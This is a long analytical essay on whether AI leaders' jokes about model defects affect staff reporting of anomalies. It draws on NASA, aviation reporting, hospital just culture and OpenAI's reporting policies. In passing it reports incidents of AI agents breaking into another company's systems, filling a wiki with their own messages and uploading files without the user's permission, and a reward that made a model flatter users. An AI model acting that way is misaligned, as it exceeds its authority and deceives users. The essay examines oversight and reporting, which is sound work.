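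The pause was probably a stronger signal to OpenAI's staff than the tone of the report. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so slowed its own progress. According to Zohar's theory, staff infer priorities from actions like giving up speed for safety. By the same theory, they would also notice how soon the model came back and whether the next one gets the same treatment.

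Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a broader comparison with aviation. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to the book, describes accident reports that run to nearly two hundred pages. One report traces an engine failure to a fatigue crack in a single fan blade, then compares that blade with 15 cracked blades found on other engines of the same type. AI companies, by contrast, offer what Yudkowsky and Soares call "cheerful guarantees" while, in their view, the warning signs accumulate.

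The comparison with aviation is useful on thoroughness. Aviation investigators follow up small cracks because disasters often begin as combinations of minor faults, and few AI companies publish anything as detailed as the investigators' reports. The comparison is less useful as evidence about tone, because in the United States these reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that does not run airlines, build aircraft or direct air traffic. Its investigators can be thorough whatever an airline's chief executive says in public. Yudkowsky and Soares also name NASA among the serious organisations that treat "surprises and oddities as big deals", but NASA's handling of the foam and Starliner problems does not support that description.

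The security researcher Johann Rehberger also applies Vaughan's concept to AI, in an essay that Willison (2025) recommends in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies let models take consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time". He attributes this misplaced trust in model output to the absence of a headline-grabbing attack, and his explanation does not involve leaders' jokes.

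### From official labels to public jokes

The soft language at NASA consisted of labels on official documents and phrases in internal messages, and none of it was meant to amuse the public. The whole argument depends on staff hearing a leader joke about a defect and concluding that such defects are minor, and the NASA cases provide no direct evidence that this happens.

Vaughan's own explanation makes her work harder to use as support for this view. She blames a "culture of production", in which schedules and budgets left no time to analyse ambiguous problems properly, and "structural secrecy", meaning that NASA's organisation hid the seriousness of problems from those responsible for oversight. Senior officials relied on the project engineers' own analyses, and the safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking. NASA's launch reviews were formal and adversarial,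 and following the rules helped convince staff that they had done everything possible for safety. Her account implies that even a serious organisation can drift into disaster without joking about its problems. People who stress incentives and reporting rules apply the same point to AI companies.

Jokes could still make things worse. Vaughan allows that leaders' phrases have some influence, and writes that "faster, better, cheaper", the slogan of the NASA administrator Daniel Goldin, had strong cultural effects. But Goldin introduced it during a budget squeeze in which NASA also cut its safety staff, so it is hard to separate the slogan's effect from that of the cuts.

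The argument is more plausible if the harm comes after staff report an anomaly. The analysts who studied the pictures in October 2002 reported the foam and recommended the more serious label, but the managers above them chose the milder one. At an AI company, an engineer might carefully document an anomaly with examples, and a colleague who remembers the last one mainly as a joke might rate the new one 1 out of 7 when it deserved a 4.

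## The view that a relaxed, blame-free tone keeps reports coming

Someone has to report an anomaly before others can judge its severity, rightly or wrongly. People hide mistakes, and oddities that might turn out to be mistakes, when they expect blame, ridicule or an uproar. On this view, a leader who talks calmly about a fault, or even laughs about it, makes it easier for the next person to mention a suspicion they aren't sure about.

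The engineer in the earlier example reported her anomaly because the expected benefit was 5 points and the burden of the effort was only 4. Suppose she is also afraid of looking foolish or getting a colleague into trouble, and this fear adds 3 points to the burden. The burden is now 7 points, more than the expected benefit, so she keeps quiet. If her boss's relaxed manner removes the fear, she reports the anomaly.

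This kind of fear seems to have been common in hospitals, where Amy Edmondson did the best-known research on it. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) cites the Harvard professor Lucian Leape, who told a congressional committee that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors. Leape thought the greatest obstacle to preventing errors was that "we punish people for making mistakes".

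### Why reports depend on trust

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed much of the theory behind this view. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argues that managers in industries with few accidents have too few failures to learn from, so they must learn from near misses and other "free lessons" instead. Staff have to report many of these, sometimes by confessing their own slips. They will do so only if they trust the company to treat them fairly, so a reporting culture depends on a just culture.

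Reason opposes a blanket amnesty because workers usually know who the habitual rule-benders are and lose respect for managers who tolerate them. To decide who deserves blame, he recommends a "substitution test" proposed by Johnston, a training captain at the airline Aer Lingus. Managers imagine someone with similar training and experience in the same situation. If that person would probably have done the same thing, blaming the worker only obscures the fault in the system.

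Reason (2000), in *Human error*, cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. A company that punished every lapse would therefore be punishing blameless people about nine times out of ten, and everyone who saw this would learn to keep quiet about lapses.

### An engineer who sets a reward badly

Marx's 2001 paper sorted conduct into four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of rules. By his 2007 interview with PSNet, he had reduced them to human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness.

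Suppose an engineer at an AI company sets the weight of a user-approval reward to 0.5 instead of 0.2. The model begins to flatter people, and she reports what she did. If she copied the number from an old file by mistake, this is human error. Under Marx's approach, the company would console her, and it could add a check that flags unexpected weights.

Perhaps she chose 0.5 on purpose and skipped the comparison run that company rules require because it takes a day and her whole team skips it for small changes. This is at-risk behaviour, for which Marx would coach her. The substitution test suggests her teammates would have done the same, so the company should also find out why they all skip the run.

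But if she had seen test results in which the model encouraged a user to stop taking medicine, understood the danger and went ahead to meet a deadline, she was reckless, and Marx would discipline her.

His answers do not depend on how much harm the model did. Many organisations find this hard to accept because of severity bias, the tendency to blame people more when the outcome is worse. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses 5 points for a medication error if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. A careful nurse whose patient died could therefore be dismissed, while a drunk nurse whose patient was unharmed might only receive coaching.

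Fear probably does the most damage in the at-risk case. Marx imagines a hospital worker who labels blood samples at the nurses' station, against the rules, so that she can quickly turn off lights that are annoying a patient. She labels another patient's blood by mistake. If she expects punishment for breaking the rule, she may say she followed it and doesn't know how the mix-up happened. The engineer could likewise not mention the skipped comparison run, and nobody would learn that the whole team skips it.

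Marx also expects that as trust grows, staff will first report faulty equipment, which carries no risk of retaliation, then colleagues' errors, then their own errors, and finally their own rule-breaking. Odd model output, such as the goblins, is closest to faulty equipment, so staff might report it even at a fairly punitive company. Admitting to having set the reward behind it takes much more trust. So a relaxed tone, if it helps, should help more with finding causes than with spotting oddities.

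### Dekker's restorative version

Sidney Dekker, a professor of safety science at Griffith University in Brisbane, objects to starting with blame. In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, he recommends asking what is responsible for an accident before asking who is. According to *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, an extract from his book, the questions in a retributive process are which rule someone broke, how badly, and what that person deserves. In a restorative process, the questions are who has been hurt, what those people need, and who is obliged to meet those needs.

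In the case of the badly set reward, users who acted on the model's flattery need to know it was unreliable. The engineer may feel guilty and need support. She could also be obliged to help repair the model and explain her mistake to whoever sets the next reward. Dekker's (2024) restorative checklist includes getting the person back to work and addressing the systemic causes of harm.

Some people suspect that this lets staff avoid accountability. Dekker answers that taking part in the repair is a form of accountability. This is convincing for the engineer who copied the wrong number, who probably wants to help anyway, but less so for the reckless one, because the restorative questions don't settle whether anyone should trust her with another reward.

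### How American aviation protects people who report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System turns these ideas into rules. It began after an investigation into a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing enough information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, launched the programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to someone else, so NASA collects the reports. NASA has received over 1.5 million, according to Boldmethod, which publishes training material for pilots.

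The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how reports are handled. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and corrects the mistake before anything happens. She sends NASA a report with a strip that identifies her. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. It then deletes anything else in the report that could identify her or others. The FAA may not use the report to take action against her.

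The FAA might still hear about the mistake from another source and find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

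The returned strip is her proof. NASA does not give this protection to reports of accidents or crimes, and forwards them to the authorities with names included. The system therefore protects reporters most when there is something to learn and no accident has happened.

The number of reports suggests that the protection works, though nobody knows how many incidents pilots don't report. It is weaker evidence that a relaxed tone encourages reporting. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of penalties, and they can want the waiver whatever tone the head of the FAA takes.

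### How alarm can silence staff

Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, has made the case for calm in AI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team at the company working on frontier AI policy and internal governance. thezvi quotes his full statement introducing OpenAI's July 2026 report, in which he called for "neither alarmism nor complacency" and recommended "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency".

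This argument supports calm, but not jokes. Mowshowitz's reply that some alarm is warranted is fair, but Ball had not denied it. Ball rejected complacency, which means he accepted that a company can be too relaxed. They disagree mainly about whether OpenAI's response was serious enough.

The reported worry that people would take the disclosure for hype somewhat supports Ball's position. A company that calls its model dangerous can seem to be boasting about the model's power. If outsiders laugh at a serious warning, the staff who wrote it may be less willing to write another, though this is a guess. Even on Mowshowitz's account, the worry affected only how OpenAI publicised the report, and the company still published it.

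Legal exposure is a more direct reason for silence. In 2022 a Tennessee court convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide after a fatal medication error. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) says that hospital leaders then had to restore nurses' faith in just culture. Nurses already feared being blamed individually for system faults before the verdict, so the case can't explain all of their fear. An engineer at an AI company may worry that if she writes that a defect is dangerous, a lawyer will later quote her in court, so she could mention it only in conversation and leave no record.

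Press attention can have a similar effect. Marx told PSNet that after a serious event, journalists, prosecutors and perhaps politicians tend to look for somebody to blame, and he worried that this could undo hospitals' progress. Leaders who publicly describe a defect as a near catastrophe may encourage people to look for a culprit, and staff can expect whoever set the reward to be judged more harshly because of severity bias.

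Nuclear power frightened the Soviet public, so the authorities presented it as perfectly safe and released nothing about accidents, even to people in the industry who needed to know. Reason quotes the engineer Grigori Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people at nuclear power stations did not tell each other about accidents. This extreme case supports the view that alarm can silence people, but it also shows that a cheerful, reassuring public tone can accompany silence.

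### Lenient towards people, strict about hazards

Just culture is meant to be lenient towards people, not hazards, so a joke about a defect does not forgive the person who caused it. Marx praises an international airline that promises not to blame staff for honest mistakes if they report them properly. The airline's policy also requires staff to report every safety issue immediately, and failing to report is one of the few things managers may punish.

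Reason is just as strict about hazards. He describes a good safety culture as one in which people do not forget to be afraid. His example of the opposite is Chernobyl, where the operators showed "a cheerful unconcern for the risks" and one plant manager said before the accident that a nuclear power plant was only a big samovar, a Russian tea urn. The remark was probably more a symptom of the managers' ignorance than a cause of it, but Reason's work does not support joking about hazards.

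A leader's tone towards the person and tone towards the hazard can combine in four ways, with invented remarks as examples:

| | Grave about the hazard | Light about the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgiving towards the person** | "Thank you for telling us. We'll delay the launch until we understand this." | "Don't worry about it, it's only goblins." |
| **Harsh towards the person** | "This could have hurt people, and whoever did it is finished here." | "Look what our reward genius has taught the model to say." |

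Reason and Marx recommend being forgiving towards the person and grave about the hazard. This should make people willing to own up and give them a reason to. Being harsh towards the person and grave about the hazard gives them the same reason but makes them afraid, so they may report the model's behaviour and conceal their part in it. Being harsh towards the person and light about the hazard is probably worst, because the engineer is ridiculed for a defect that her boss doesn't think is important.

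Defenders of relaxed talk usually have in mind a leader who forgives the person and treats the hazard lightly, and this combination is harder to judge. It removes the engineer's fear, which counted for 3 points against reporting. But if it also lowers the expected benefit to 3 points, as the joke did in the earlier example, the effort of reporting alone outweighs that benefit and she still keeps quiet.

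*Beyond Blame*, a study based on interviews with 28 specialist physicians in Britain, suggests that tolerance of error can discourage reporting. Blame deterred the doctors from reporting incidents, but they also commonly accepted that errors were inevitable and concluded that reporting them was "pointless". Their tolerance made blame less of a deterrent but gave them another reason not to report. As far as anyone knows, the doctors did not learn this attitude from a leader's jokes, so the study supports only the general point.

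A defender of light talk can reply that people do not fully separate the two tones. Because of severity bias, an engineer who hears her boss call a defect grave may expect harsher punishment, whatever the policy promises. Playing down the defect might then protect her better than a sincere promise of forgiveness. This is the best argument for joking, and it is plausible if the defect is harmless. If the defect might be harmful, a leader could protect her more safely by thanking her in front of her colleagues.

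In his goblin jokes, Altman treated the defect lightly and did not mention whoever had designed the reward, so the jokes fit neither row of the table.

### Just culture in American hospitals

Even the recommended combination may be hard to put into practice. In *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, Edwards (2018) found very few benefits from just culture in US hospitals. The study combined a survey of 270 hospitals with public quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. Of the 270, 211 said they had adopted just culture. More than half thought it had helped, and 27% saw no apparent effect, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*.

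Edwards found no link between just culture and published measures of safety beyond what chance would produce. Physician's Weekly (2018) reported that only 45% of staff in the national survey said their hospital responded to error without punishment, a modest improvement since 2007. Self-reporting by staff was among the top three ways of finding cases to review at only 25 of the 270 hospitals, and these were no more likely than the others to have adopted just culture. Edwards wrote that reporting oneself in such a hostile environment would be "career suicide". The one encouraging result was that doctors' reviews of each other's work were somewhat better at the 33 hospitals that rated the effect of just culture as strongly positive.

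Mark Graban, a management consultant and advocate of just culture, replied in Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures”?* (2018). He asked what it meant to have "adopted" just culture, since a culture does not change all at once, and suggested that hospitals where staff still feared blame had not really adopted it. He also pointed out that the national survey covered hospitals whether or not they had adopted just culture.

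Graban is right that Edwards did not measure how far each hospital had put just culture into practice, and people there understood the idea in very different ways. In the national survey, managers rated their hospital's response to error about 20% more favourably than staff did, so a hospital's own claim to have a just culture is weak evidence of what its nurses experience. But Graban's reply makes just culture hard to test, because anyone can say that a hospital where it failed never tried it. Edwards's advice to be cautious is reasonable for anyone about to spend money on a programme, though his study doesn't show that fair treatment fails to encourage reports.

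Later work also found a gap between policy and experience. For *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) interviewed 20 doctors, medical students and managers at an English hospital trust and observed five meetings. Psych Safety, a website on psychological safety, draws the lesson that staff can remain afraid despite a fair process if they have not heard of it or do not believe it will protect them. Advocates of just culture accept that the problem persists. In *Is Your Organization Still Punishing Human Error?*, which promotes an article written with The Just Culture Company, ECRI says that nearly half of nurses still believe hospitals hold errors against them.

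At Mersey Care, another English trust, managers began responding to incidents by asking what had happened instead of who had done it, and let the staff involved give information early on. MiP, a union for health service managers, reports that disciplinary cases in one of the trust's four divisions fell by almost two thirds between 2016 and 2017. The figure doesn't show whether staff reported more incidents. But staff could see that fewer colleagues were being disciplined, which is better evidence that mistakes are forgiven than a chief executive's joke about a model.

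## The view that incentives and reporting rules matter more than tone

Managers at Mersey Care changed what happened to staff after an incident, and pilots who report their mistakes to NASA can avoid a penalty. Neither arrangement depends on how leaders talk in public. On the third view, reporting depends on rules and incentives like these almost everywhere. Staff report an anomaly when they have somewhere to send the report, a duty to send it, protection afterwards and some sign that reporting helps. They keep quiet when they would be penalized for a delay. On this view, a leader's joke has at most a minor effect on reporting, and may only reflect priorities that staff already know.

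Evidence from other industries fits this view fairly well. The airline that Marx praised makes reporting a duty, and seeing a response might have persuaded the British physicians who called reporting "pointless". American hospitals fit less well, since many adopted just culture and their staff still feared punishment.

Deadlines can easily outweigh tone. In the earlier example, the engineer counted the quarter of an hour it took to log an anomaly as 4 points of effort. In the week before a launch, she might count it as 12, because her own work is late and her entry could hold up the release. If she sees a 5% chance that the anomaly matters, reporting it is worth 5 points to her. If a solemn speech from the chief executive doubled her estimate to 10%, reporting would be worth 10 points, which is still less than 12, so she would not log the anomaly.

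The jokes might also seem harmful even if they have no effect. Imagine ten AI companies that are rushing to release models and ten that are not. Staff report 20% of anomalies at the rushed companies and 60% at the others. Leaders joke about defects at eight of the rushed companies but only two of the others. The average reporting rate is then 28% at companies where leaders joke and 52% at companies where they don't. Rushing causes the whole difference in this example, but anyone who compared only these two averages would think that jokes nearly halve reporting.

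### Four causes of drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes four mechanisms by which AI companies could drift towards disaster, none of which involves leaders' tone. It draws these mechanisms from the Challenger accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like friction, until people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous.
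- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy*, which Vaughan described at NASA, keeps information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as a regulator and the companies it regulates come to work together too comfortably.

The accident at Three Mile Island is the one most closely connected to unreported anomalies. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the nuclear plant, and the operators misread confusing instruments. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators had become used to fixing small anomalies informally without systematically reporting or analysing them, because nobody can run a plant while treating every anomaly as a possible crisis. If that is right, the workload was enough to keep anomalies from being reported, even if nobody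 joked about them. Scholars more often blame the accident on the reactor's complexity, and Barkett and colleagues offer their explanation as a complement to that one.

The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 illustrate competitive pressure and weak oversight. When Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. The new engines altered how the plane handled, so Boeing added software to compensate. It later gave the software more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

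Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI companies. A handful of laboratories race each other, and rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure, so an evaluation that might delay a release is an obstacle. Companies treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each one makes stricter standards harder to argue for. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work from different information, and a researcher's concern may never influence the decision to launch. The companies also write, run and enforce the policies that should restrain them, much as Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft.

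The claim about oversight is the best supported, because anyone can read the companies' policies and see who enforces them. The claim about secrecy relies heavily on accounts from safety researchers who resigned and publicly criticised their employers. These accounts are useful, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of employees.

Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases help show how drift works but not how often it ends badly, and that although conditions at AI companies are consistent with drift, "consistency is not proof". A company that loosens its safety policy may be drifting, or it may have learned that the old policy was a poor one. They suggest that future work could partly distinguish the two by checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would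 point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to drift.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that awareness of a danger doesn't prevent drift if the organisation's structure stays the same. AI companies talk about the risks of their products far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and for some, this talk is part of their commercial identity. If awareness is not enough, speaking gravely about risks is not much of a safeguard. Barkett and colleagues admit that this part of their argument is easier to assert than to verify.

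Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules will be enough on their own, because people at NASA and Boeing drifted into unsafe practices while following procedures. They want safety staff who can stop a launch and don't answer to the managers under pressure to ship, written replies to safety objections, and a no-fault reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots. But they also want companies to teach staff about normalization of deviance and to expect a systematic investigation of odd model behaviour. A leader who jokes about such behaviour could plausibly undermine that cultural change.

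### Whether current rules cover a harmless-looking anomaly

The coding model that thanks the compiler is a fair test of OpenAI's reporting rules, because the habit looks harmless but might not be.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. It bans retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating the person who spoke up, and expects managers to support people who are unsure. Employees can go to the compliance team or use an anonymous line, which has been open since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

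OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct such as fraud or harassment. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and doesn't review them through a formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, may take the matter as high as a board committee, and tells the employee when the review is over. OpenAI invites employees who aren't sure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway. It also encourages staff to raise safety concerns, but thinks they can often do this best in ordinary discussions of research and launches.

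That preference is sensible, since judging a model's behaviour takes a lot of context. But it means the policy hardly applies to the compiler anomaly. Until the engineer believes that a polite model could hurt someone, she has only the options she always had, such as a chat channel or a bug log.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 after its models had broken into another company's systems, comes closer to covering her case. Any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. If reviewers decide against disclosing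 a case, an employee who disagrees can go to senior leaders.

A case need not be harmful to qualify. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) explains that the framework is for misalignment, such as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. One of the first six reports was about an agent that uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation. The engineer could therefore flag her polite model, but the reviewers would probably set it aside because thanking a compiler does not evade oversight. Her case would be stronger if someone traced the habit to a reward for looking helpful, but that would require an investigation before she filed the report.

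The framework's deadlines apply to publication and don't require anyone to flag a case. They could slightly discourage flagging if staff worry that a doubtful case will mean colleagues have to write a public report within six business days. The process is also "internal and voluntary", as the analyst Lian Jye Su told the Associated Press, though Su considered it a step in the right direction.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding, but it deals with catastrophes. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it lets employees report potentially catastrophic safety issues or violations of the act to California's attorney general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this law and its European counterpart, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident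 as an example of severe harm. The compiler anomaly is far less serious. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not even cover the episode in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages.

The law may still help indirectly. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it detects safety incidents, and its internal response plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report. But the plan applies only after someone decides that an odd output is a potential incident.

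The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to people. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly. A model's politeness fits them even less. EU whistleblower law protects a wide range of people, including former employees, job applicants and contractors. OpenAI's policy for its European staff covers good-faith reports even when it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law. But the report has to be about a potential breach of EU law, so a report that a model thanks a compiler would not qualify, because no law forbids it.

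### What twelve companies promise in writing

Companies could promise more than the law requires, but most promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

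Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories they have already named, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A training defect that nobody foresaw is an unknown risk almost by definition, so the frameworks are weakest on the kind of risk the engineer most needs them to cover. The companies also promise little independent checking. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, so it is unclear who would notice if a product team ignored her report.

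The assessment rates risk culture and leaders' tone separately from formal structures such as audit and board oversight. This separation helps in examining whether tone matters apart from rules, but the scores are based on written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A company's framework can earn credit for promising that executives will emphasise safety, and memes those executives post would not lower its score.

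Vague promises also weaken the incentive that SB 53 creates. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

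### Where tone could still matter

These rules apply only after someone has judged that an anomaly could be harmful, unauthorised or illegal, and people who think tone matters can reply that it influences this judgement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode at first because it saw the agents' activity as more of the misalignment it had already documented. NASA's managers reasoned similarly when they called foam loss "in-family". No evidence links jokes to OpenAI's decision, but a habit of treating defects as funny could make people more willing to accept that an anomaly is more of the same.

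Reporting rules can move this discretion from engineers to the people who triage their reports, but they can't remove it. Suppose a company required its 2,000 employees to log every oddity, and each logged one a week. If someone spent 15 minutes on each entry, triage would take 500 hours a week, the full-time work of 12 or 13 people, who would still have to decide which entries deserve a closer look. AI judges could do most of the sorting, but somebody would have to choose the score at which a person steps in.

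The three views can therefore all be partly right, because they concern different parts of one decision. In the running example, the engineer reports an anomaly if

100 × p > effort + fear

where p is the probability, in her estimate, that the anomaly matters. Those who think jokes do harm expect a joke to lower p. Those who favour a relaxed tone expect it to lower her fear. Reporting channels and deadlines change the effort, and credible protection from retaliation also lowers the fear.

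The table uses the same invented numbers as before. Reporting is worth 5 points if leaders are grave about defects and 3 if they make light of them. Fear subtracts 3 points if leaders are harsh towards people and nothing if they are forgiving. Effort subtracts 1 point with a one-click form, 4 in an ordinary week and 12 just before a launch.

| | Grave about defects, harsh towards people | Grave about defects, forgiving towards people | Light about defects, forgiving towards people |
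|---|---|---|---|
| **One-click form** | Reports (5 against 4) | Reports (5 against 1) | Reports (3 against 1) |
| **Ordinary week** | Silent (5 against 7) | Reports (5 against 4) | Silent (3 against 4) |
| **Week before a launch** | Silent (5 against 15) | Silent (5 against 12) | Silent (3 against 12) |

In this example, leaders' tone affects whether an employee reports an anomaly only in an ordinary week, when the benefits and drawbacks of reporting are nearly equal. If the form is easy enough, she reports it regardless of tone, and just before a launch she never does. Different numbers would shift these thresholds, and nobody has measured how many decisions at an AI company are this closely balanced.

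The table also treats tone and deadlines as independent, but they probably aren't, because the chief executive who posts the memes usually also has a say in the launch date. Postponing the launch by a month would help the engineer in the bottom row more than any change of tone.

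## Whether staff take their cue from what leaders say in public

A chief executive who posts a joke about a defect is usually talking to customers. An engineer who has just seen the defect in her own work may miss the post or dismiss it as marketing. The joke can help or harm defect reporting only if she notices it, takes it as a guide to her own work, and changes her behaviour. Nobody has tested that whole sequence, but marketing researchers have studied how employees react to messages meant for customers, and the internal effects of some organisations' public statements about safety are partly visible.

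### Staff as an audience for advertising

Gilly and Wolfinbarger (1998) found in a qualitative study that employees judge their employer's ads by whether the promises are true, whether they share the values expressed, and whether customers will like the ads. Employees also hear about the ads from family and friends. OpenAI engineers are in much the same position when relatives send them the goblin meme.

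The same two researchers later measured this in *Employees as internal audience* (Celsi and Gilly, 2009). They surveyed 607 employees of a technology company they call Apex and 472 employees of a Californian hospital, none of whom worked in marketing. Everyone looked at their employer's current ads, then rated how proud the ads made them and how much the ads reminded them that they were there to serve customers. Employees who expected the ads to work felt prouder, and prouder employees were more focused on customers. A rise of one standard deviation in pride went with a rise in customer focus of 0.82 standard deviations at Apex and 0.49 at the hospital.

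These associations are strong, but they are weak evidence that the ads changed anyone. Every participant saw the ads, so there was no comparison group. The questions about customer focus were also about the ads, and someone who liked the ads would probably agree with most of the flattering statements about them. Celsi and Gilly treat the feelings as temporary and did not measure what participants did afterwards.

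Their hospital survey also shows that staff can easily miss a public message. Only 39% of respondents had seen the campaign, which ran in a local magazine, before the researchers showed it to them.

In *Understanding Employee Perceptions of Advertising Effectiveness*, Bondesson and Rosengren showed 314 employees of a food retailer one of six ads each. How much employees liked an ad predicted whether they believed it would be effective far better than how accurate they thought its claims were. The researchers summarise the employees' reasoning as "If I like it, our customers will". They knew of only a handful of studies on employees and consumer advertising. Of those they cite, Hughes (2013) comes closest to examining behaviour. It found that salespeople's effort on a brand depended on how they thought consumers saw its advertising, and that this effort affected sales.

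The effect may also vary between employees. *Can I Live Up to That Ad?* (2010) describes two experiments at a Swiss bank that tested whether ads motivate service staff to behave like the model employees in them. The results depended partly on what the staff believed about ability.

Advertisements are meant to sell, and reporting a strange output is very different from selling. An engineer who is proud of her funny chief executive might work harder for users, but she might also be less keen to find fault with the product. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

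### An insider's account of OpenAI

Staff at OpenAI are probably less likely to miss what their leaders say in public than staff at that hospital were. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year there and helped to launch Codex, wrote that the company "pays a lot of attention to twitter". He said that if a tweet about OpenAI went viral, someone inside would probably read it and consider it, and a friend of his joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes". He also regularly saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. Staff therefore probably saw the "extra goblins" meme.

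But French-Owen was mainly describing attention to what the public posts, which a consumer company has commercial reasons to follow. He did not write that staff treat the chief executive's posts as guidance. Staff had a more direct source in Slack, the chat service that carried nearly all internal communication and where executives, including Altman, regularly joined in. An engineer who wants to know what Altman thinks of anomaly reports can see how he responds to one there. French-Owen's account is also one person's and predates the goblins, and he stressed that teams differed a lot.

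He also observed that OpenAI's researchers had a lot of freedom to choose their problems, and that most research got done because a problem had caught somebody's interest. Problems that people considered boring or already solved probably didn't get worked on. In a company like that, a joke about a defect might encourage researchers to investigate it rather than discourage them, because goblins are more fun to study than a badly calibrated confidence score. The joke would do harm mainly if it made people think the problem was solved.

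### Alcoa and the speech to investors

Paul O'Neill's first speech as chief executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa is probably the most famous case of a leader's public words changing a company. In October 1987 he told investors that he intended to make Alcoa the safest company in America and to aim for zero injuries. In the version the website Speakola posted as *Safety will be an indicator that we're making progress* (2015), his listeners asked about inventories and capital ratios, and he replied that to understand how Alcoa was doing, "you need to look at our workplace safety figures".

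According to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), injuries that caused a worker to miss a day fell 92%, from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) reports a higher rate of 0.23 at the end of O'Neill's 13 years in charge, which is still a fall of 88%.

American workplaces were getting safer in general, but not by nearly as much, so something at Alcoa was working. Conway and Svenson (1998), in *Occupational injury and illness rates, 1992–96*, found that many industry sectors had cut their rates by 20 to 30% or more. A 30% fall would have taken Alcoa only from 1.86 to 1.30. Alcoa later reported a rate of 0.121 and called it an 85% improvement since 1992, which implies a rate of about 0.8 in 1992. So more than half of the improvement came in O'Neill's first five years, before the period that Conway and Svenson studied.

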